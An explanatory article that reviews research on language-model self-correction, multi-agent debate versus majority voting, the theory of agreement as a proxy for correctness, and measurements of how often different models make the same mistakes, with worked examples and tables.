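# Disagreement between different language models as a prompt for self-correction

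## How a model reviews its own answer, and what a second model changes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One remedy that takes little computation is self-correction, in which a model checks and revises its own earlier answer without being told whether it was right. A second remedy is to have the model read an answer from another model, called a peer, before it decides whether to revise. If a question has one right answer and the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the first model has a reason to check its answer again.

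*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a geometry puzzle. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A turn? The model divided B's circumference by A's and answered 3. When asked to reflect, it found no error in its formula or arithmetic and replied that it was confident in 3. An opposing debater then argued that A's trip around B adds another turn, for a total of 4. The correct answer is 4 because, if A has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r, not 3r.

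However, the debater's prompt told it to disagree, and in Liang and colleagues' main experiments both debaters ran on the same model. A conflicting answer led to the correction of a mistake that had survived re-reading, but the example doesn't show whether a different model would have disagreed without being told to. On 200 counter-intuitive questions of this type, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after self-reflection and 37.0% with the debate.

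### Why a second look by the same model is weak

When a model checks its own answer, it relies on the same training and parameters that produced the answer, and usually works in the same conversation. If it has learned a wrong fact, or tends to solve every rolling-circle problem by simple division, it makes the same mistake in the check. Liang and colleagues call the result "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model has settled on an answer, further reflection produces no new approach.

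Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of having already answered. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked each question again. In half of the conditions, they hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx" in the transcript. They also varied a line of advice, presented as coming from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was blank. This adviser was fictional, so they could choose its answer and stated accuracy.

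Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, although its knowledge was the same in both cases. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared when the experimenters attributed that answer to another model.

Blind copying does not explain this bias. In a side experiment, the model had to pick the even number out of two, and the experimenters presented the wrong choice as its earlier answer. The model abandoned that choice 74.5% of the time, but abandoned its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. So a model can drop a visible mistake when the right answer is easy for it to work out. The bias matters most on questions where the model is unsure, which are also those where a check would be useful.

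Whether a model wrote the answer it is judging may matter less when it can see the full reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models that judged answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The reasoning misled models to a similar degree whether they judged their own answers straight after writing them or acted as outside judges. A second model may therefore lose part of its advantage if it reads the first model's reasoning before forming its own answer.

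### What asking again does to accuracy

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and listed any problems, then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy had fallen from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA.

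Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When they restored that rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%. The rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but users can't apply it without the answer key.

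After a revision, a right answer can stay right or become wrong (a corruption), and a wrong answer can become right (a recovery) or stay wrong, possibly as a different wrong answer. Zhang counted these four outcomes for openly downloadable models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (September 2026). BoolQ, in the table, is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

| Model and test | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change |
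| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | +6.5 points |

Only recoveries and corruptions move the score. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model recovers and *h* the share of right answers that it corrupts, then

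change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, 35.0%. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the larger, yet its accuracy rose while the larger model's fell. The difference came from their initial accuracy, which was 17.4% for the smaller model and 89.3% for the larger. A model that is right 90% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils its right ones to break even. The better a model already is at a task, therefore, the less likely a routine second pass is to help.

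Some of the recoveries behind the large gain on GSM8K may have fixed the answer's format rather than its reasoning. Zhang warns that token limits and the method of extracting answers can change these counts.

Wording also matters, though mean accuracy on BoolQ fell under all five instructions that Zhang tried. Eleven models revised the same initial answers under instructions ranging from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to switch. Accuracy fell least under the neutral instruction, and stronger pushes to switch added more corruptions than recoveries. Results were more mixed across the wider panel of 29 models, which includes no commercial frontier models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

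In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, however, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them while still writing the answer. Planted errors may be easier to catch than mistakes that follow from what the model has learned. Still, these results make the 2023 claim that models cannot correct themselves too strong. Self-correction sometimes works, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell when.

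### Confirmation bias in the choice of tests

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes. In the experiments above, a model showed it by sticking to its own answer. The bias can also affect which evidence a model looks for, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this form with a game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2-4-6, then proposes other triples and learns only whether each one fits. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player suspects "rising by two", testing 8-10-12 or any other triple that rises by two will never reveal the mistake. Testing 1-2-10 would reveal it, because that triple fits the rule without rising by two.

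Jhaveri and colleagues had models state a guess before each test, for up to 45 turns. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that agreed with it, so a lower ratio means more bias. They ran eight models, testing three Qwen3 models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning first. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the eleven runs. In Wason's original study, people who got the rule at their first announcement averaged 1.79, and those who got it wrong averaged 0.24. Models with higher ratios found the rule more often. Thinking mode raised the three Qwen3 models' success but lowered their ratios, so less bias cannot explain that gain.

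Two instructions borrowed from research on people raised success in the six thinking-mode runs from 42% to 56%, averaged across the two instructions. The first was to take a property of the model's last triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. The second was to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that do not. Without thinking mode, the first instruction brought a small gain and the second a small loss.

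The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own outputs under the "opposites" instruction. With up to five retries, it then solved 60% of the competition mathematics problems in AIME 2025, compared with 33% without this training. The difference was not significant for the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers told the model each time it was wrong, so this tested retrying rather than self-correction.

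The number game measures how a model gathers evidence, not how it reviews a finished answer. It does suggest that a second model with a different answer could help by proposing cases that would refute the first model's guess, since a model working alone rarely proposes such cases itself.

### How a debate works

The standard way of exposing models to each other's answers comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Multi-agent debate runs as follows:

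1. Several model instances answer the question separately, each with its reasoning.
2. Each instance receives the answers of the others.
3. Each writes a new answer in the light of what it has read, keeping or changing the old one.
4. The exchange and the revision repeat for a set number of rounds.

Du and colleagues describe the instances as converging on a shared answer. If the instances still disagree after the last round, a majority vote can decide the answer.

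In a homogeneous panel, all the instances in the debate run on the same model, so they differ only through random variation in how the model generates text, unless their prompts assign different roles. A heterogeneous panel uses different models. One example is ReConcile, which the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a round-table conference among diverse models. Du and colleagues mostly ran debates between copies of one model, but they also tried pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard. On a set of 20 problems, which is too small to support a firm conclusion, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11 alone, and the two together solved 17.

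Debate also takes more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison is with a method that uses a similar amount. One such method is self-consistency, which samples one model many times and takes the most frequent answer. Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo through two rounds of debate on GSM8K, using nine responses per question, and got 83.0%. Self-consistency with nine responses got 88.2%, so debate between copies of the same model had no advantage over a simple vote here. The comparison did not include a panel of different models.

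### Two uses of disagreement

The first use of disagreement is to prompt a model to revise its answer, and models do respond to it. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice made Gemma switch 39.2% of the time when its own answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. In the hidden condition, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below about 77%. Disagreement from a peer can thus make a model change its answer without giving it a good reason to, and can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

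In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had that model and three others review them. Two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come as much from using a capable reviewer as from using a different one. As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude.

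The same ambiguity affects *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). On all 12 tests of bias and toxicity, Mistral-7B improved more with feedback from a DeepSeek model than with an instruction to correct itself, but the experiment did not separate the value of an outside view from the reviewer's quality.

The other use treats agreement as a proxy for correctness, without requiring any model to revise its answer. If several models give the same answer, a user or a training program takes it as probably right, and if they split, as suspect. In training, an answer the models agree on becomes a pseudo-label, which the program treats as correct without an outside check. Du and colleagues already suggested reusing the answers from debates as training data.

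"Confirmation bias" can refer to a model keeping to its own answer within a conversation, in which case the damage ends with that conversation. The term also refers to a training process that rewards a model for repeating its own mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer in most of its samples, a majority vote marks that answer as correct, training makes it more frequent, and the next vote is more lopsided. Labels from a different model can break this loop, unless that model makes the same mistake.

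## What theory says agreement and disagreement can show

If two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their wrong answers are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 1.3% of all questions. They therefore agree on 65.3% of the questions, and an agreed answer is right 64 / 65.3 = 98% of the time.

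Now suppose the errors overlap. Each model is still 80% accurate, but both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. Each model is then wrong alone on 8% of the questions, which leaves 72% where both are right. They share a wrong answer on 0.12 × 0.6 = 7.2% of the questions, so they agree on 79.2% in total, and an agreed answer is right 72 / 79.2 = 91% of the time.

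| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Only the first model right | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Only the second model right | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| Chance that the first model is right when the two disagree | 46.2% | 38.5% |

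The overlapping pair's agreed answers are wrong more than four times as often as the other pair's. The overlapping pair may still look more trustworthy because it agrees more often, 79% of the time compared with 65%.

Disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong. In the table, when the two models disagree, each model's chance of being right falls from 80% to 46%, or to 38% if their errors overlap. With overlapping errors, neither model is right in 23% of the disagreements. Choosing between the two answers requires further information, such as the models' past accuracy. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, with independent errors, only the stronger model is right on 27% of the questions and only the weaker on 7%. The stronger model would therefore lose accuracy if it adopted the weaker model's answer whenever they disagreed.

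Errors can overlap this much without any direct link between the models, simply because the same questions are hard for both. Suppose neither model ever fails on two thirds of the questions, and each fails 60% of the time, independently, on the remaining third. Each is then 80% accurate overall, and both are wrong on 0.36 / 3 = 12% of the questions. A tempting wrong option would also make the models give the same wrong answer. How much the errors of real models overlap has to be measured.

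### Co-training and its independence condition

The idea of using agreement in place of correct answers is older than language models. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, a way to train two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They tested it on the task of picking out the home pages of university courses. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to that page. Both started from 12 labelled pages. Each then repeatedly labelled the pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The combined classifier had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for one trained on the 12 labelled pages alone.

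Blum and Mitchell assume that the two sources of evidence are independent given the label. Once we know whether a page belongs to a course, the words on the page must carry no further information about the words in the links. In 2001 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Michael Littman and David McAllester proved that, under this condition, the rate at which two classifiers disagree limits how often either one is wrong.

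A simplified case with two labels shows why. Let the classifiers err independently with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, both below one half. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so

disagreement = *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) = *e*₁ + *e*₂(1 − 2*e*₁).

The last term cannot be negative, so the rate of disagreement is at least *e*₁, and by the same argument at least *e*₂. This rate is therefore an upper limit on the error rate, and anyone can measure it without knowing the correct labels. The full theorem also covers more than two labels and adds a term for the limited size of the sample.

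If classifiers' errors are not independent, the disagreement rate is no longer a ceiling on the error rate. Two classifiers that each err on 20% of items should disagree on 32% of them if their errors are independent. If both err on the same 12% of items, they disagree on only 16%, which is below their 20% error rate. Someone who assumed independence would infer from that 16% an error rate of about 9%.

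Blum and Mitchell designed their classifiers to use different evidence. Two language models usually receive the same question, and much of their training text comes from the same public sources. They are therefore likely to make the same errors more often than independent models would, which makes their agreement look more reliable than it is.

Adding more models helps less when their answers are correlated. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters,

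*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of models and ρ is the largest correlation between any two models' choices of the same option. In the overlapping example ρ is 0.5, so five such models count as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them ever counts as two. Liu and colleagues use this quantity in an upper bound on the chance of a wrong vote. For the models in the example the bound exceeds 100%, so it puts no limit on their error rate. The effective number is more useful as a guide to how quickly extra voters stop adding information. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making the decisions of AI agents auditable, gives the same principle in words: an added agent is worth the decorrelation it brings. It treats the application to language models as a modelling assumption, not a theorem.

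### Why debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

The calculations above apply to answers that models give separately. Analyzing debate requires a further assumption about how models revise their answers after reading each other's. In a separate formal theory of debate from AI safety, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that two debaters who play optimally would let a judge with limited computing time settle a very large class of problems. As *TRACE* points out, that guarantee depends on optimal play and a specified judge, and does not extend to ordinary discussion between language models.

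In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a simple model of ordinary discussion. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and when it reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Its belief in an answer, meaning the probability that it will give that answer, is the answer's count divided by the total of all its counts. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

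Consider an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and so a belief of 0.75. If a peer gives the right answer, the counts become (4, 1) and the belief rises to 0.80. If the peer gives the wrong answer, they become (3, 2) and the belief drops to 0.60. A peer that is itself right with probability 0.75 produces an expected belief of

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75.

Any one debate can move the agent up or down, but the average stays where it was. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. More generally, if the agent has belief *p* and total count *n*, and the peer has belief *q*, then

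expected new belief = *p* + (*q* − *p*) / (*n* + 1).

A peer with a belief of 0.9 raises the agent's expected belief to 0.78, and a peer with a belief of 0.6 lowers it to 0.72. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected belief stays the same for any agent whose belief equals the average belief of those it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents that read only some of the others may not, and Choi and colleagues give counterexamples for agents arranged in a line or a ring.

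In this model, a different peer helps an agent only if the peer is more accurate, and the more accurate agent becomes less accurate in the exchange. Suppose two agents with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.9, each with a total count of 4, both add the two answers to their counts. The weaker agent's expected belief rises to 0.775, the stronger agent's falls to 0.875, and the average stays at 0.825. Choi and colleagues extend the neutrality result to this average, provided that all agents read each other and have equal total counts. Experiments that swap one debater for a different model can test whether real models behave this way.

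Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. For example, if five agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, a majority vote over their first answers is right 89.6% of the time. If every agent then adds all five answers to its counts, average accuracy remains 75%, but the agents share the same evidence and tend to be right or wrong together, so a vote over their second answers is right only 86.7% of the time.

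Voting helps only when the right answer is the most probable one, because it strengthens whatever answer the model already favours, including a mistake. If each agent's belief in the right answer is only 0.4, a vote among five picks it 32% of the time, less often than a single agent would.

The theoretical model's least realistic assumption is that agents simply count answers. This ignores the reasons given for each answer, which debate is meant to exchange. The result applies to language models that treat each other's messages as votes, and whether real models do so is an empirical question.

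### Debate against voting in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on seven sets of up to 300 questions. The sets included arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. Each run used five copies of the same model. In the comparison below, every copy reads all the others' answers, and a vote decides the final answer.

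| Average over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes from one test of 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Over the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. The two methods were also close for larger models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, three GPT-4 agents scored 87.2% with a vote and 87.8% with debate.

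Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how final answers are extracted. When Choi and colleagues applied Du and colleagues' extraction rules to Qwen's GSM8K answers, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. Voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore have arisen because the software failed to recognise correct answers.

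Choi and colleagues tested neutrality directly by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. Accuracy stayed nearly flat in most cases, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Neutrality also describes the later rounds of these debates better than the first, because the tracking begins at round 1, which in the paper's notation comes after the first exchange. On arithmetic, single Qwen agents scored 81.4%, whereas the debaters averaged 54.0% in round 1, so the largest change on that test seems to have been a loss that came before the first tracked measurement. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 67.7% for single agents to 71.7% in round 1.

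Much of the accuracy that debate loses comes from agents abandoning right answers. In one variant, Choi and colleagues fixed each agent's answer once it was right, which requires an answer key. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. They also tried having agents keep any answer that matched the majority, which requires no key. This raised the average to 75.2%, still below the plain vote.

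None of these experiments used a panel of different models. In the closest test, the agents had different personas, such as "Mathematician" and "Lawyer", but all ran on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Diverse first answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the counting model and looked for changes that would make debate better than neutral. One change was to start from more varied answers, by sampling ten and selecting five that include as many distinct answers as possible.

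The proof that this helps assumes that the selection increases the number of distinct answers, and that having more distinct answers never makes the final answer less likely to be right. The first assumption is easy to satisfy. The proof depends mainly on the second, which can fail in the counting model itself. Suppose that the ten samples contain six copies of the right answer and four different wrong answers. The procedure keeps one right answer and four wrong ones, so the right answer's share drops from 60% to 20%, and agents that only count answers will move away from it. Variety helps if the agents can recognise a right answer when they read it.

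With the selection, the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of that increase comes from sampling ten answers instead of five. In ordinary debates, the number of distinct first answers correlated only very weakly with the gain from debate (0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama across 26,624 cases), so variety accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in gain. Harder tests produced both more varied answers and larger gains, so difficulty may explain some of this small correlation.

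The diverse start beat a simple vote on most of the tests. It did worse than the vote on the full MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, where it scored 74.3% to the vote's 76.4% with Qwen, and 68.7% to the vote's 71.1% with Llama.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

The other change by Zhu and colleagues was to weight each answer by the confidence its author states. In the earlier example, let a peer with belief 0.75 state full confidence when it is right and half confidence when it is wrong. A right answer adds 1 to the agent's count, a wrong one adds only 0.5, and the expected belief becomes

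0.75 × (4 / 5) + 0.25 × (3 / 4.5) = 0.767.

If the two weights are swapped, so that the peer is more confident when it is wrong, the expected belief falls to 0.733. Whether weighting by confidence helps or harms therefore depends on whether the peer is more confident when it is right.

Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that belief rises on average whenever confidence and correctness are positively correlated. The proof replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which is not valid in general. Suppose right answers have full confidence 51% of the time and almost none otherwise, while wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.5. Right answers then have slightly higher confidence on average, yet the agent's expected belief falls from 0.75 to 0.748. The conclusion does hold under the stronger condition that, for every level of confidence, right answers are at least as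 likely as wrong ones to exceed it.

Real models meet even the weaker condition only narrowly. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On hard questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.576 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.644 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues raised these figures to 0.754 and 0.763 by training both models with rewards for accurate confidence. They then trained the models to use each other's confidence in debate. At first the models learned to ignore their peers and print only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

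After this training, debate with confidence beat the untrained models' vote by 0.5 points on the full MMLU for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were 1.5 and 6.2 points. Some of the improvement comes from training rather than confidence. On GPQA, with the diverse start, Qwen scored 36.1% when it learned to use confidence and 35.3% when it learned only to pick the best answer from a group. In each debate, all the debaters were copies of one model. If two different models use the confidence scale differently, the one that tends to report higher confidence will carry more weight, whether or not it is more accurate.

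### Trained critique

Liu and colleagues extend the counting model to debaters that also examine their peers' reasoning. In each round, an agent adds its peers' answers to its counts, then adds a second amount based on its own judgement of their arguments, which they call private critique. If that judgement favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises.

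Suppose the agent with counts of (3, 1) reads one answer from an equal peer, then adds one count of its own, which goes to the right answer with probability 0.85. Its expected belief is (3 + 0.75 + 0.85) / 6 = 0.767. If the critique keeps the same 0.10 advantage over the current belief, the next two rounds raise the expected belief to 0.779 and 0.789. Each gain is smaller than the last because the counts keep growing. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Together, these effects predict an early improvement that fades and can reverse.

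Under the theorem, debate helps when reading the debate improves an agent's judgement, which is close to what the theorem assumes. It does identify the skill a debater needs, which Liu and colleagues tried to train. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote eight solutions. The program picked one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, shuffled their order and prompted the model to resolve the conflict. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, both in its first attempts and after seeing the conflict. The comparison model received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

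The researchers then ran five copies of each model through one round of debate on four mathematics tests. The comparison version of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after debate. For the version trained on conflicts, debate raised the average from 56.7% to 61.6%. Debate raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base by 0.1 points without this training and 3.5 points with it. With the training, the smaller model made more recoveries on all four tests and fewer corruptions on three. A shorter training run also beat the comparison model in debate, so extra computation alone does not explain the result. But two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

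On most of the tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts. The skill transferred weakly beyond mathematics. On four other tests, one round of debate raised the trained models' average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points and lowered the comparison model's by 1.2 points. These results are good evidence that models can learn to benefit from a conflicting answer. The training needed an answer key, so the results do not show that disagreement can replace one.

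### When one right answer can outweigh a majority

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion, that debate is more accurate than a vote over the first answers. In their model, each agent is unsure which "latent concept", or interpretation of the task, is right. The agent treats every answer it reads as evidence about the interpretation that produced it, and updates by Bayes' rule.

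The rolling-circle puzzle can illustrate the update. Suppose that an agent gives a 30% chance to the right interpretation, in which the trip around the large circle adds a turn. Two peers answer 3, and each of those answers is three times as likely under the wrong interpretation. A third peer answers 4 and explains the extra turn, a response 30 times as likely under the right one. The odds in favour of the right interpretation become

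(3 / 7) × (1 / 3) × (1 / 3) × 30 = 1.43,

or a probability of 59%. A majority vote would have chosen 3. If the explanation were less distinctive, and only five times as likely under the right interpretation, the probability would fall to 19%.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The right interpretation gives the best chance of a right answer.
- The wording of the question fits the right interpretation better than any other.
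- No agent rules out an interpretation completely.
- Given an interpretation, an agent's answer depends on nothing else in the question or the discussion, and the agents' answers are independent of each other.
- At least one first answer fits the right interpretation better than any other. Hu and colleagues call this the initial seed.

The second condition excludes many of the questions on which a check would be most useful. These include trick questions, such as the rolling-circle puzzle, in which the wording suggests the wrong interpretation.

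After the first round, the agents' answers are no longer independent, because the agents have read the same messages. Even first-round answers can be correlated if the agents share a flaw. Suppose that the two peers that answered 3 are copies of one model that always makes this mistake. The second copy then adds no information, and the correct probability for the right interpretation is 81%. An agent that treats the copies as independent arrives at 59% because it gives their shared error too much weight. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model and describes how varied answers can strengthen a correct hypothesis and correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception.

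In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary sampling produced no right first answer, and so no seed, for Qwen on about a fifth of the questions and for Llama on about a quarter. Those shares would be higher if lucky guesses without sound reasoning did not count as seeds. A seed is also not enough by itself. Five agents with a belief of 0.75 produce at least one right answer 99.9% of the time, but debate does not improve them in the counting model of Choi and colleagues, where every answer counts once. In the theory of Hu and colleagues, a good explanation can outweigh several bad ones.

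In experiments where language models judged answers, Hu and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy with debate than with majority voting. This result supports the procedure as a whole but does not test the assumptions individually.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two theories by starting a discussion only when the first model seems unsure. It measures doubt by the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, rather than by asking the model how confident it is. Across 2,000 answers by Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini to mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.5% when the least probable piece of the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when that probability was below 0.50. This signal tracks correctness, at least in mathematics, but about one in seven of the most confident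 answers was still wrong, and a rule that consults a second model only in cases of doubt would leave those mistakes in place.

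## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they succeed or fail together on 82% by chance. For two independent models that are each 50% accurate, the figure is 50%. Accurate models therefore have high raw agreement whether or not they share any weakness. To find correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models share more often than their accuracies alone would predict, researchers have to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

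### A chance-adjusted measure

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made this subtraction in 2020 for image classifiers, with a measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Models whose errors are independent score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. However, the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores the probability each model assigns to its answer.

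Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fix both problems with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. They keep the fraction but use the probability that each model gives to each option. For one question,

observed agreement = sum over all options of *p*₁ × *p*₂,

which is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA uses the average of this sum over all questions. For questions with *k* options,

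chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.

Goel and colleagues illustrate the measure with two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answer is A for question 1 and B for question 2.

| | Model 1's probability for A | Model 2's probability for A | Observed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
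| Question 1 (A is right) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 (B is right) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

Average observed agreement is 0.61. Model 1 gives the right option an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, and model 2 gives it (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models prefer A both times, which makes them both right the first time and both wrong the second.

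If only the final answers are available, CAPA gives the chosen option a probability of 1. In the previous section's table, the pair of 80% accurate models with independent errors then scores 0, and the pair with overlapping errors scores 0.40.

CAPA's chance level assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If nearly every model tends to pick the same wrong option, or some questions are hard for all of them, CAPA will be above zero even for models that have nothing else in common, so it measures how much two models overlap but doesn't identify the cause.

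### How often wrong answers match

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with over 12,000 questions and up to ten options for each. For every pair of models, Bradley counted how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both had missed. All pairs matched more often than random choice among the wrong options would predict, by 2.97 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13.15 for the median pair.

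All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each of these questions. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and for six of these the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one right option. Near-unanimous disagreement with an answer key can therefore be a sign of a faulty key.

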